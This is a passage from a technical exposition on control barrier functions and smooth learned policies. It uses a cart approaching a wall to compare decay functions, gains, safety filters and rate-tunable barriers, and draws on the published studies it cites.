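*POISE* (2026) works on a different part of the learning system. It smooths the *critic* and leaves the training rule for the policy network, or *actor*, unchanged. The critic is a network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and training moves the actor towards actions with high estimates. If the action with the highest estimate jumps from one state to the next, the actor's output is likely to jump as well.

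For a single action variable, the critic's ratings form a peak with curvature B around the highest-rated action. When the state changes, the peak moves, and the ratings have a slope q at the old action. To a first approximation, the new peak is q/B away, and keeping the old action gives a rating q²/(2B) below it. A slope of 0.2 moves the peak by 0.1 if the curvature is 2, but by 2 if the curvature is 0.1. Earlier critic-based work penalised slope changes and low curvature separately. *POISE* penalises the combination q²/B, which is small when keeping the old action would lower the rating only slightly.

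In the main experiment, the method reduced the smoothness score on six simulated tasks by an average factor of 5.9. The older methods CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP, retrained under the same conditions, reduced it by factors of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.1. The uncertainty range for ASAP was 0.9 to 1.3, so it may have had no effect with this learning algorithm, which Kwak and Hwang had not used. With an algorithm they had used, ASAP reduced the score by a factor of 1.4.

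The factor of 5.9 needs a caveat because the penalty weight for each task was chosen on the test runs themselves. A single rule for the weight, fixed beforehand on separate runs, gave a factor of 6.2. But on Hopper, a task with a one-legged hopping robot, the reward under this rule was 26 per cent lower than that of the policy without a penalty. The experiments also include LipsNet, an actor network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant. On Hopper, LipsNet alone lowered the score only from 2.65 to 2.15, and adding the critic penalty lowered it to 0.50.

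Both studies judge a method by its total reward and its smoothness score, and neither of these measures counts safety violations. Total reward can reflect accidents if the task penalises them, but it mixes them with everything else the task rewards and does not show how often they happen. The smoothness score does not register them at all. It breaks the sequence of actions into oscillations of different frequencies and adds up their sizes, with more weight for higher frequencies:

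score = (2/T²) Σ f |â(f)|,

where T is the number of steps, f is the frequency in cycles per run and â(f) is the size of the oscillation at that frequency. The sum leaves out f = 0, the constant part of the signal. A controller that never changes its action therefore gets a score of exactly zero, the best possible, whatever the action does to the machine. These results are good evidence that engineers can make learned policies much smoother, but they do not establish that smoother policies enter unsafe states less often.

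### Smooth drift into the wall

A cart that drives towards the wall at a steady 2 m/s satisfies every requirement above. Its u̇ is zero, which is within any limit r. Its policy gives the same action in every state, so L is zero. The CAPS penalty, the Grad-CAPS penalty and the smoothness score are also zero. The cart still hits the wall after 5 seconds. *Smooth drift* is motion into an unsafe state under actions that change slowly or not at all.

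Requiring the cart to start from rest does not prevent the collision. With r = 0.5 m/s², the cart can reach 2 m/s after 4 seconds, having covered 4 m, and hit the wall 3 seconds later. With r = 0.01 m/s², it can accelerate at that rate all the way and hit the wall after 44.7 seconds at 0.45 m/s. Grad-CAPS would not penalise this second approach, because the speed rises by the same amount at every step.

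If the limit is r = 0, a cart that starts from rest can never begin to drive, so on an ordinary track it stays where it is. On the conveyor belt that runs towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, it hits the wall after 20 seconds without having acted. Many machines, like the cart on the belt, need continual correction to stay safe. The experiments in *POISE* give some idea of the effect. When the simulated hopping robot and a two-legged walking robot had to hold each action for four steps, policies trained without a smoothness penalty lost 97 and 98 per cent of their reward, respectively. Even policies trained with the critic penalty lost 42 and 34 per cent.

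### Erratic actions that keep the cart safe

Conversely, a controller can change its actions abruptly and still satisfy the barrier condition. With γ = 0.2 per second, the condition lets the cart approach at any speed up to 0.2d. Suppose its controller alternates every tenth of a second between standing still and driving at exactly 0.2d. At its starting distance of 10 m, the speed jumps between 0 and 2 m/s, which would make the ride intolerable for passengers. But the cart never exceeds the permitted speed, so it never reaches the wall, by the proof for the linear condition. After 10 seconds, half of which it has spent standing still, it is 3.68 m away. The condition also places no limit on reversing, so the controller could alternate between 0.2d and full reverse, with jumps of at least 2 m/s at every distance.

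This controller needs a clock, but a policy that depends only on position can be equally erratic. For example, the cart could drive at 0.2d in odd-numbered millimetres of the track and at 0.1d in even-numbered ones. Around 5 m from the wall, its speed would switch between 1 and 0.5 m/s more than 600 times a second. The policy has no finite L, but it satisfies the barrier condition everywhere.

Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026) note in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that a safety mechanism that strictly overrides a learning policy's actions introduces discontinuities into both the system's behaviour and the learning process. Softer safety constraints avoid these jumps but offer limited assurance of safety. Cao and colleagues' design shifts gradually from pursuing the task to preserving safety as the risk increases, and they tested it on a physical cart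 that balances a pole. A safety filter based on the barrier condition may also leave jumps in place, because it passes on any proposed action that satisfies the condition, even one very different from the last.

The table gives an example of each combination for a cart that starts 10 m from the wall.

| Behaviour of the cart | Change in action | Barrier condition with γ = 0.2 per second | Outcome |
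|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at 0.5 m/s, then at 0.2d once it is within 2.5 m | At most 0.1 m/s² | Satisfied | Never reaches the wall |
| Drives at 2 m/s throughout | None | Violated | Hits the wall after 5 s |
| Alternates between 0 and 0.2d every 0.1 s | Jumps of up to 2 m/s | Satisfied | Never reaches the wall |
| Alternates between 0 and 2 m/s every 0.1 s | Jumps of 2 m/s | Violated | Hits the wall after about 10 s |

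### Whether enough smoothness would make a system safe

Tightening a limit on how fast actions change over time does not make a controller safe, and can make it less safe, because a limit on acceleration is also a limit on braking. From 2 m/s, the cart needs 4 m to stop if r = 0.5 m/s² and 20 m, twice the length of the track, if r = 0.1 m/s². If r = 0, the cart keeps its initial speed forever.

The reply has more force for smoothness over states. If a policy keeps the cart still at the wall and changes little from one position to the next, the cart cannot be moving fast just in front of the wall. This reasoning leads to a barrier condition. Let ḣ(x) be the rate of change of the margin in state x when the system follows its policy, and suppose that

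- ḣ is Lipschitz over the safe set: |ḣ(x) − ḣ(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all x and y in the set;
- ḣ(y) ≥ 0 at every point y on the boundary;
- h(x) is at least c times the distance from x to the boundary, for some constant c > 0.

Then the system satisfies ḣ ≥ −(L/c)h throughout the safe set. To prove it, take any state x in the set and let y be the boundary point nearest to it. Applying the three assumptions in order gives

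ḣ(x) ≥ ḣ(y) − L |x − y|

  ≥ −L |x − y|

  ≥ −(L/c) h(x).

The result is the linear barrier condition with gain γ = L/c. For the cart, h = d, so the margin equals the distance to the boundary and c = 1. The policy u = 0.2d gives ḣ = −0.2d, which is zero at the wall and has L = 0.2 per second. The gain is therefore γ = 0.2 per second, which is exact for this policy.

The assumption about the boundary is needed however smooth the policy is. The policy u = 0.1d + 0.1 is smoother than u = 0.2d, with L = 0.1 per second, and it starts more slowly from 10 m, at 1.1 m/s. But u is still 0.1 m/s at the wall, which the cart reaches after 24 seconds. The steady 2 m/s policy is the extreme case, with L = 0 and ḣ = −2 m/s at the wall.

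The assumption concerns ḣ, so a policy that is safe in one setting can fail in another while being just as smooth. On the belt that runs at 0.5 m/s, u = 0.2d gives ḣ = −0.5 − 0.2d. L is the same as before, but ḣ is −0.5 m/s at the wall, and the cart reaches the wall after about 8 seconds.

The assumption about c excludes margins that are too flat near the boundary. Suppose the designer uses h = d² and the cart drives toward the wall at a steady 1 m/s. Then ḣ = −2d, which is Lipschitz with L = 2 and zero at the wall, so the first two assumptions hold, but the cart still crashes. No positive c satisfies the third assumption, because d² becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of d as the cart gets close. The margin's gradient is zero at the wall, which Nagumo's theorem also rules out.

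The safe set can be unbounded, but L must be finite. The parabola example from the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues, where ḣ = x₁h + 1, meets the other two assumptions. On the boundary, ḣ is 1. The vertical gap above the parabola, h, is never less than the shortest distance to it, so c = 1 works. But ḣ changes more steeply with x₂ as x₁ grows, so no single L covers the whole set, which is why the set can be safe without h satisfying any barrier condition.

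Even when all three assumptions hold, L/c may be larger than necessary. With the margin h = d/(1 + d) and the policy u = 0.2d, L is 0.2 per second. Over the 10 m track, the largest possible c is 1/11, so the result gives a gain of L/c = 2.2 per second. Direct calculation gives ḣ = −0.2h/(1 + d), so a gain of 0.2 per second is enough. The larger gain is still valid, but it permits a much faster approach than the policy produces.

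Smoothness over states therefore means that the policy's behaviour can change by at most L for each unit of distance from the boundary. This holds whether the behaviour at the boundary is safe or unsafe, so smoothness alone doesn't create safety. When the behaviour at the boundary is safe, smoothness adds an explicit gain to Nagumo's theorem, and with it a lower bound on the margin at every later time.

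The result is harder to apply to a learned policy than to the cart, because the proof needs an L that holds for every pair of states. The penalties in CAPS, ASAP and L2C2 reduce typical differences in the states sampled during training, but the worst difference remains unknown. A designer would also have to check ḣ on the whole boundary, including states that the policy never visited during training. But this check is possible before the system runs, because a policy assigns one action to each state. An action-rate limit alone does not determine what the controller does at the boundary, because two carts can obey the same limit and reach the same position at different speeds, depending on what each was doing a moment earlier.

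## What the shape of the class-K function permits

At the boundary, α(0) = 0, so the barrier condition does not let the margin shrink, whichever α the designer picks. Away from the boundary, what the controller may do depends on that choice, which for the cart has so far mostly been the linear function α(h) = 0.2h. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* that the user chooses α and that it can have a dramatic effect on how a system behaves. The values of α at positive margins limit how fast the system may approach the boundary. Whether the system stays safe depends on the values at zero and just below it.

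### Four speed limits for the cart

Consider limits of the form

α(d) = 2(d/10)^p,

with d in metres and α in metres per second. Every such limit allows the cart 2 m/s, its top speed, at its starting distance of 10 m. The exponent p = 1 gives the linear limit 0.2d, while p = 2 gives 0.02d², p = 3 gives 0.002d³ and p = ½ gives 0.632√d.

The earliest time at which the cart can reach a given point follows from dividing distance by speed. At margin h, the condition allows the margin to shrink at no more than α(h), so losing a small amount dh takes at least dh/α(h). Adding up these times between a starting margin h₀ and a lower margin h₁ gives

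T = ∫ dh/α(h), taken from h₁ to h₀.

A cart that always drives as fast as the condition permits takes exactly this long. Its margin follows the solution of ẇ = −α(w), and the margin of any other cart that starts from the same point and satisfies the condition stays on or above that curve. When α is linear, the curve is the exponential bound.

| Speed limit | Distance after t seconds at the limit | Earliest time at 5 m | At 1 m | At 0.1 m | Speed allowed at 1 m |
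|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, 0.632√d | 10(1 − 0.1t)², until t = 10 | 2.9 s | 6.8 s | 9.0 s | 0.63 m/s |
| Linear, 0.2d | 10e^(−0.2t) | 3.5 s | 11.5 s | 23.0 s | 0.2 m/s |
| Quadratic, 0.02d² | 10/(1 + 0.2t) | 5.0 s | 45 s | 495 s | 0.02 m/s |
| Cubic, 0.002d³ | 10/√(1 + 0.4t) | 7.5 s | 247.5 s | about 7 hours | 0.002 m/s |

The four carts behave almost alike over the first half of the track but differ in the last metre. The cart under the cubic limit practically stops once it is within a metre of the wall, although the condition still allows it to move closer. All four carts have the same safe set, d ≥ 0.

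The choice of function also determines how close the cart can get to the wall before the condition slows it. If the cart's intended speed is a steady 0.5 m/s, the square-root limit starts to slow it 0.63 m from the wall, the linear limit at 2.5 m, the quadratic at 5 m and the cubic at 6.3 m. Within 10 m of the wall, a larger exponent always gives a stricter limit, so a policy that satisfies the cubic limit there also satisfies the other three. Beyond 10 m the order reverses. At 20 m the cubic limit would allow 16 m/s and the square-root limit only 2.8 m/s, a difference that would affect a faster cart but not this one.

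Only the cart under the square-root limit can reach the wall. It brakes at a constant 0.2 m/s² and arrives after 10 seconds at zero speed. For exponents p below 1, the travel-time integral down to zero margin is finite and gives an arrival time of 5/(1 − p) seconds, which is 50 seconds for p = 0.9. With p = 0, the limit no longer depends on distance, and the formula gives the 5 seconds that an unrestricted cart takes to hit the wall at full speed. For p ≥ 1, the integral is infinite, so the cart keeps approaching the wall without ever touching it.

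Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, regard this kind of lower bound on the margin as the main attraction of control barrier functions. They point out that Nagumo's theorem is enough to certify that a system can remain in a set, and that the newer control barrier function condition also limits how fast the system may approach the edge. Their formal version of the guarantee assumes that α is locally Lipschitz, which admits the linear, quadratic and cubic limits but excludes the square root, because its slope is infinite at zero.

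### The reciprocal barrier as a cubic limit

The cubic row describes a condition that researchers actually proposed, the early reciprocal one, Ḃ ≤ γ/B with B = 1/h. It is easiest to read as a statement about B², which may grow by at most 2γ per second. From that, Ames and colleagues derived the bound in their 2016 paper:

h(t) ≥ 1/√(2γt + 1/h(0)²).

With γ = 0.002 and h(0) = 10 this is the cubic cart's path.

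They also considered a logarithmic barrier, B = −log(h/(1 + h)), under the same condition. In terms of h, it corresponds to

α(h) = γ(h + h²)/log((1 + h)/h),

which behaves like γh³ at large margins and is only slightly stricter than a linear limit at very small ones. If γ is again chosen to allow 2 m/s at 10 m, the cart can be 1 m from the wall after 136 seconds and 0.1 m from it after about 28 minutes. So Ḃ ≤ γ/B does not describe one behaviour. Two barriers that both become infinite at the wall, held to the same inequality, differ by more than six hours over when the cart may come within 10 cm.

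### Early and late slowing

Multiplying α by a constant keeps its shape but changes where the cart starts slowing. Suppose the cart's target speed is 2 m/s throughout and the linear limit γd caps its actual speed. The cart must start slowing at d = 2/γ, where it also brakes hardest, at 2γ m/s².

| Gain γ | Slowing begins at | Hardest braking | Time to come within 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per second | 10 m | 0.4 m/s² | 23.0 s |
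| 1 per second | 2 m | 2 m/s² | 7.0 s |
| 5 per second | 0.4 m | 10 m/s² | 5.1 s |
| 20 per second | 0.1 m | 40 m/s² | 4.95 s |

A larger gain lets the cart slow later and more sharply. Most of the time saved comes from the first increase in gain. Raising the gain from 5 to 20 per second saves about a tenth of a second and quadruples the braking.

The wall simulation by Moon and colleagues has the same structure, with γ = 3 per second and the safety line at 3 m. Their baseline controller approaches at half the object's position per second, so an object at 10 m moves at 5 m/s. The filter limits the speed to 3(x − 3), which equals the baseline speed of 0.5x at x = 3.6 m. There the filter takes over, and the braking jumps from 0.9 to 5.4 m/s². With γ = 1, it would have taken over at 6 m and braked at 3 m/s². In their plot of velocity against position, the path is two straight lines, and the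 steepness of the second is γ.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, describes the trade-off similarly and adds that a steep α makes the barrier condition harder to satisfy, because a last-moment stop may need more force than the machine has. This is true of machines with inertia, but it does not follow from the inequality itself, since a larger α loosens the condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) at any fixed positive margin. The cart sets its speed directly and can stop at once, so every gain in the table is achievable. Kim calls such systems passively safe, meaning that they remain in the safe set when the action is zero, and warns against treating success on them as evidence about machines that need room to brake.

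For systems like the cart, the strict limit can be impossible to satisfy. If the cart is on a conveyor belt that moves towards the wall at 2 + 0.1d metres per second, it still approaches at 0.1d when reversing at its top speed of 2 m/s. It never reaches the wall, and it satisfies the linear limit 0.2d. But 0.02d² is smaller than 0.1d everywhere within 5 m of the wall, so no permitted action satisfies the quadratic limit there. A larger coefficient shrinks the region where the limit fails but does not eliminate it. The problem is that the cart can at best stand still at the wall. Ames and colleagues proved in 2016 that if the safe set is compact and the motion on its boundary points strictly inwards, the system satisfies ḣ ≥ −γhᵏ inside the set for every whole number k ≥ 1, given a large enough γ for each k.

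A designer thus has to check that the class-K function α suits the system. According to *Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions* (2025), people often choose a function and assume that it is adequate. Ong and colleagues instead let the safety filter rescale α while the system runs.

### Which functions guarantee safety

Nothing so far explains why α has to be a class-K function. Konda, Ames and Coogan asked in *Characterizing Safety* (2019) for the weakest requirement that still works. They replace α by a continuous function μ, which need not be increasing, and impose

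ḣ(x) ≥ −μ(h(x))

in every state, unsafe ones included. Then they study a single number w that starts on the boundary and shrinks as fast as the inequality allows:

ẇ = −μ(w), w(0) = 0.

This equation can have several solutions. If even the lowest of them never becomes negative, μ is called a *minimal function*. The safe set is then forward invariant, because the margin of a system that starts in the set stays at or above that lowest solution.

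The definition requires solving an equation, so Konda and colleagues also give a test. A continuous μ is minimal exactly when one of these holds:

- μ(0) is negative, so the margin has to grow at the boundary.
- μ(0) = 0, and μ is zero or negative at all margins slightly below zero, so the margin may not shrink there.
- μ(0) = 0, and μ takes both signs arbitrarily close below zero. However short the step down, it would cross a level at which the margin has to rise.
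- μ(0) = 0, and μ is zero or positive just below zero, but the integral of 1/μ from −ε to 0 is infinite for every small ε. The margin may shrink out there, but it would need for ever to get away from zero.

None of the four cases involves positive margins. The square root, the cubic and the other shapes in the table differ only in how they limit the approach to the boundary. Once extended to negative margins, they all pass the test in the same way, because an extended class-K function is negative below zero, which is the second case. Under the square-root limit, the cart may reach the boundary in finite time, but extending the function prevents it from going further.

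The proof through Nagumo's theorem requires the inequality only inside the safe set, but it assumes Lipschitz motion and a nonzero gradient on the boundary. Konda and colleagues note that under these conditions, any function that is zero or negative at h = 0 keeps the system in the safe set, whether or not it is increasing. A strictly increasing function gives the controller more freedom as the margin grows and, outside the set, requires a faster return the further away the system is.

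Dropping the gradient assumption extends the method to sets with corners. Konda and colleagues use the system

ẋ₁ = −ax₁ + bx₂, ẋ₂ = cx₁ − dx₂,

where a, b, c and d are constants that are zero or positive, and the margin is h = x₁x₂. The safe set consists of two opposite quadrants of the plane, which touch at the origin, and there the gradient is zero. But

ḣ = −(a + d)x₁x₂ + bx₂² + cx₁² ≥ −(a + d)h

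in every state, since squares are never negative. This is a linear limit with gain a + d, it holds both inside and outside the set, and the set is forward invariant. The same approach can prove that a system stays at a single point or on a closed loop. Such sets have no interior, so the gradient of a margin that describes them has to vanish.

### A crash that satisfies the inequality

An example from the same paper shows what happens when neither set of assumptions holds. The state is a single number x, the motion is ẋ = −1, the margin is h = x³, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. If x is a cart's distance to a wall, the cart drives toward the wall at a steady 1 m/s and so leaves the safe set.

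The rate of change of the margin is

ḣ = 3x² · (−1) = −3x².

Inside the safe set x is the cube root of h, which turns this into

ḣ = −3h^(2/3).

The function α(h) = 3h^(2/3) is class-K because it is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The system satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) with equality at every point of the safe set, including the wall, where both sides are zero, yet the cart still passes through the wall.

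Nagumo's theorem does not establish the conclusion, because the gradient 3x² vanishes at x = 0. This makes ḣ zero there even though the cart is moving at full speed. The comparison argument fails because it requires the inequality to hold outside the set too. An extended class-K function would require the margin to grow there, but the margin keeps shrinking at a rate of 3|h|^(2/3).

No other choice of μ would help. For w < 0, μ would have to be at least 3|w|^(2/3), so the time needed to sink from 0 to −ε would be at most ε^(1/3) seconds. Because this time is finite, the fourth case in the test does not apply. The other three require μ to be negative, or at least not positive, somewhere at or just below zero. For μ(w) = 3|w|^(2/3), the lowest solution from w(0) = 0 is −t³, which equals the cart's margin t seconds after it meets the wall.

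Such problems can remain even with a well-chosen margin. Let h = d, whose gradient is 1, measure the distance to a safety line in front of the wall, and let the cart follow the policy u = 3|d|^(2/3) on both sides of the line. The margin obeys the same equation as before. A cart on the line has speed zero and can stay there forever, but d = −t³ also solves the equation, and then the cart moves past the line towards the wall. The policy is not Lipschitz at d = 0, so the equation does not determine what the cart will do.

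### The same limit under different margins

If h = d³, then ḣ = 3d²ḋ, and the inequality ḣ ≥ −3h^(2/3) reduces to ḋ ≥ −1 at every positive distance. The inequality therefore only caps the speed of approach at 1 m/s, and no constant positive cap rules out a crash. It looks like a barrier condition because the margin h is the cube of the distance.

How fast a controller may let the cart approach the wall depends on h as well as α. With α(h) = 3h^(2/3) and h = d, the limit is 3d^(2/3) m/s, which falls to zero at the wall. With the same α and h = d³, the cart may move at 1 m/s right up to the wall.

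Linear limits survive this change of margin better than others. Suppose that ḣ ≥ −γh, and let H = hᵖ for some positive p. At positive margins,

Ḣ = p hᵖ⁻¹ ḣ ≥ −p hᵖ⁻¹ γh = −pγH.

The limit on H is again linear, with gain pγ, and it permits the same actions. A cart with h = d and γ = 0.2 per second behaves like one with h = d³ and γ = 0.6 per second. Two published gains are therefore comparable only if their margins are comparable. If one gain is three times the other, the controllers may differ in caution, or one engineer may have used distance as the margin and the other its cube.

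For other powers the exponent changes as well. A limit α(h) = chᵠ on h becomes

Ḣ ≥ −pc H^(1 + (q − 1)/p).

With q = 3 and p = 2, the cubic limit on distance becomes a quadratic limit on distance squared. With q = 0 and p = 3, the constant limit on distance becomes a limit on distance cubed, proportional to its two-thirds power. The exponent stays on the same side of 1 because measuring the margin differently cannot change whether the cart arrives in finite time.

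Changes of margin other than powers can bend a linear limit. For the bounded margin h = d/(1 + d), the condition ḣ ≥ −0.2h works out at

u ≤ 0.2d(1 + d).

Near the wall, this limit is almost 0.2d. At 1 m it allows 0.4 m/s, and at 10 m it allows 22 m/s, eleven times as much as the same gain allows with h = d. A change of units, by contrast, does not affect a linear gain. If the designer measures d in centimetres instead of metres, γ is still 0.2 per second, but the quadratic coefficient falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. This is a practical advantage of the linear choice, in addition to its simple solution.

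### Recovery from outside the safe set

With an extended class-K function, the barrier condition also requires a system outside the safe set to return, and the required speed of return differs among the four limits. Suppose the cart's safety line lies several metres in front of the wall and a disturbance has pushed the cart 1 m past the line. The simplest way to extend each limit to negative h is to set α(−h) = −α(h).

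| Limit | Retreat speed required at 1 m past the line | Latest time to halve the overshoot | Latest time to return to the line | Furthest overshoot under a steady push of 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.63 m/s | 0.9 s | 3.2 s | 0.025 m |
| Linear | 0.2 m/s | 3.5 s | None | 0.5 m |
| Quadratic | 0.02 m/s | 50 s | None | 2.2 m |
| Cubic | 0.002 m/s | 750 s | None | 3.7 m |

The limits that were strictest as the cart approached the line are the most lenient as it returns from the wrong side. Only the square root requires the cart to reach the line within a finite time. Under the others, the cart must keep getting closer but may never reach it. In the simulation by Moon and colleagues, with γ = 3 per second, an object that starts 1 m past the line first retreats at 3 m/s and is about 5 cm past it after one second.

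The last column of the table concerns a cart that starts in the safe set and drives as fast as its limit allows while something pushes it towards the wall at an extra 0.1 m/s. It crosses the line and keeps going until the retreat that the limit demands balances the push. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, treat this case in general. With a linear limit of gain γ, and a disturbance that can shrink the margin by at most δ per second beyond what the condition allows, the system stays in the slightly larger set

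h + δ/γ ≥ 0.

For the cart, the overshoot δ/γ is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 m. Ten times the gain would cut it to 5 cm. A large gain allows a faster approach inside the set, but it also holds the cart closer to the line once the cart is outside.

The bound requires δ to be limited, and a controller that is safe without disturbances does not ensure this. Kolathaya and Ames give the system ẋ = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2. With u = 0, the system satisfies the linear condition with a gain of 1 and returns to the set even from an unsafe start. But if the state starts at x = 2 and a constant disturbance adds 1 to the action, the state goes to infinity in about 0.7 seconds, because the effect of the disturbance grows with x². The policy u = −x² counters this growth and keeps x at or below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

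Outside the set, a larger gain also makes the condition harder to satisfy. At 1 m past the line, a gain of 3 per second requires a retreat at 3 m/s. The object in the simulation could do this because its speed was unbounded. The cart's top speed is 2 m/s, so it can satisfy the condition only up to 0.67 m past the line. With a gain of 0.2 per second, it could do so up to 10 m past the line.

Some safe systems cannot return to the safe set if they start outside it. In another example from Konda and colleagues, the motion is ẋ = x and the margin is h = x. A system that starts at x ≥ 0 stays there, so the set is forward invariant, but one that starts at −0.1 moves away and reaches −1 after 2.3 seconds. No extended class-K function satisfies the barrier condition, because the margin shrinks at every point outside the set. The function μ(w) = −w does satisfy it, and is minimal by the fourth case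 of the test.

Definitions differ on whether the system must return to the safe set after leaving it. Hirsch and colleagues impose the condition only where h is positive and note that other authors also require a sufficiently quick return. A designer who wants recovery can use different slopes inside and outside the set, because an extended class-K function only has to be continuous, increasing and zero at h = 0. With a limit of 0.2h inside the set and 2h outside it, the cart slows down gently as it approaches the line and, if something pushes it 1 m over, returns at its full speed of 2 m/s.

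## Choosing the decay rate and changing it during operation

After choosing a shape for α, a designer still has to choose its numerical values. In MathWorks' control-design software, the user can adjust how aggressive the constraint is by changing a constraint factor γ and a constraint power β, as described in the manual page *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*.

Suppose the cart has to reach a loading point 0.5 m from the wall, with a constant target speed of 2 m/s, and is subject to the linear limit γd. The trip takes 15 seconds with γ = 0.2 per second, 7.2 seconds with γ = 0.5 and 5.4 seconds with γ = 1. If loading has to start within 10 seconds, γ must be at least 0.31 per second. Increasing γ to shorten the trip makes the cart brake later and harder.

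### Intervening early or late

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, put this choice into a single setting s between 0 and 1. Their filter is for digital controllers, which update at fixed intervals, and it requires

h(next step) ≥ (1 − s) h(now).

With s = 1 the margin may fall to zero in one step, so the filter only prevents the system from leaving the safe set. With s close to 0 the margin can hardly shrink. Lower values of s made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly on a real electric motor after a sudden change in the requested voltage. In a simulation of a car at 30 km/h with a constant unsafe steering command, the filter also intervened earlier and more gently with s = 0.05 than with s = 0.1.

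How fast the margin may shrink depends on both s and the length of a step. The car's controller updates every 50 milliseconds, so s = 0.1 guarantees that at least 12 per cent of the margin is left after one second. The motor's controller updates every 150 microseconds, so even its most cautious setting, s = 0.2, guarantees only that at least 23 per cent is left after one millisecond.

For a cart that updates its speed ten times a second, the condition is u ≤ 10sd, so s = 0.02 gives the limit 0.2d, and s = 1 corresponds to a gain of 10 per second. Larger gains are unsafe at this update rate. With γ = 20 per second, a cart 0.1 m from the wall is allowed to move at 2 m/s, and at that speed it would hit the wall before the next update. The proof for the linear condition assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but here it is enforced only at each update. Wabersich and colleagues prevent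 such a collision by never allowing the margin to fall by more than its current value in one step.

### Gains that leave no permitted action

*Feedback Optimization with State Constraints through Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proves that, for the controllers it studies, the quadratic program has a solution everywhere in a compact region if the gain exceeds a finite threshold. For the cart on the belt that runs at 2 + 0.1d metres per second, the linear condition requires a gain of at least 0.1 per second.

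According to *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025), cautious settings often keep the program solvable but make progress slow, while aggressive ones can make it unsolvable or unsafe when actions are limited. For example, a gain that permits more actions now can leave a vehicle too little room to brake later.

Caution can fail as well if the surroundings move. Suppose that a second wall, 2 m behind the cart, advances at 0.5 m/s and stops after 22 seconds, when the two walls are 1 m apart. Let e be the distance to the wall behind. With the same gain γ for both walls, the cart's speed has to satisfy

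0.5 − γe ≤ u ≤ γd.

Such a speed exists only if γ(d + e) ≥ 0.5. With γ = 0.2 per second, the conditions become incompatible after 19 seconds, when the walls are still 2.5 m apart. The filter then has no solution, even though the cart could stay safe by standing in the middle of the space that will remain. If γ is at least 0.5 per second, the conditions remain compatible throughout.

### Rate-tunable control barrier functions

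Parwana and Panagou (2023), in *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, let the gains change while the system runs. They treat the parameters of α as extra state variables with dynamics of their own. For a linear α with a variable gain ν, the combined system is

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, ν̇ = F(x, ν),

where the designer chooses F so that ν stays within a bounded range. A margin is a *rate-tunable CBF* if, for every safe starting state, there is a starting value of ν that leaves the filter a permitted action at all later times. An ordinary CBF is the case where ν never changes and one value serves every starting state.

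Changing the gain doesn't undermine the safety proof as long as ν stays bounded. The argument for a constant gain now gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) exp(−∫ν dt),

with the integral running from 0 to t. If ν never exceeds N, the margin is at least h(0)e^(−Nt), which is the guarantee for a constant gain of N. Parwana and Panagou also prove a converse for systems whose safe paths all remain in one compact region.

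With several constraints, each has its own gain, and the constraints are *compatible* in a state if at least one permitted action satisfies all of them. To keep them compatible, the controller repeats four steps:

1. It solves the quadratic program with the present gains and applies the resulting action.
2. It predicts the state one time step ahead.
3. For that state, it finds the gains with the smallest sum for which some permitted action satisfies every constraint. This is a linear program.
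4. It sets each gain to the designer's preferred value or to the minimum from step 3, whichever is larger. The minimum can be multiplied by a factor above 1 to leave some room.

Suppose the cart between the two walls has a preferred gain of 0.2 per second for both. If it is about to be 0.8 m from the wall ahead and 1.2 m from the one behind, the preferred gains would require a speed of at least 0.26 m/s and at most 0.16 m/s, which is impossible. The linear program returns minimum gains of 0 for the wall ahead and 0.42 per second for the wall behind. The controller therefore keeps the gain for the wall ahead at 0.2 and raises the gain for the wall behind to 0.42, which permits any speed from 0 to 0.16 m/s. Once the wall behind stops, both gains can return to 0.2.

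Parwana and Panagou test the method on simulated cruise control. A car travelling at 20 m/s starts 100 m behind another, which is moving at 10 m/s and slows down for the first ten seconds. The follower has a target speed of 24 m/s, must stay at least 10 m behind, and can accelerate or brake at no more than about 0.4 g. The condition on distance has two gains, because force affects distance only through speed, and they start at 0.5 and 0.7. With fixed gains, the program stops having a solution before the 50-second simulation ends. With tuning, it always has a solution, and the car closes to the minimum distance and holds it. Only the gain that starts at 0.7 changes, rising as the car nears its force limit and later returning to 0.7.

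The tuned gains were compared only with the fixed values they started from, so better fixed values might have worked too. The four steps also cover only the next time step, which is why Parwana and Panagou describe the method as suboptimal. The controller by Kim and colleagues accepts a set of parameters only after validating it over a longer, finite prediction horizon, using a group of neural networks to make the check fast. They show that safety is preserved if this validation holds over each successive update interval.

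### Optimal-decay control barrier functions

A filter can also choose the decay rate in the same calculation as the action. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) multiplies α by a variable ω and adds ω to the quadratic program. In the version that Ong and colleagues analyse, with a preferred value of 1, the filter solves

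minimise ½|u − k(x)|² + ½p(ω − 1)²

subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −ωα(h(x)) and ω ≥ 1.

The weight p sets the price of departing from the designer's α.

If ω is unrestricted, the inequality limits the approach only at the boundary, where α(h) is zero and ω has no effect. Inside the safe set, α(h) is positive, so a large enough ω makes the inequality true for any action. For example, a cart 1 mm from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s satisfies ḣ ≥ −0.2ωh with ω = 10,000.

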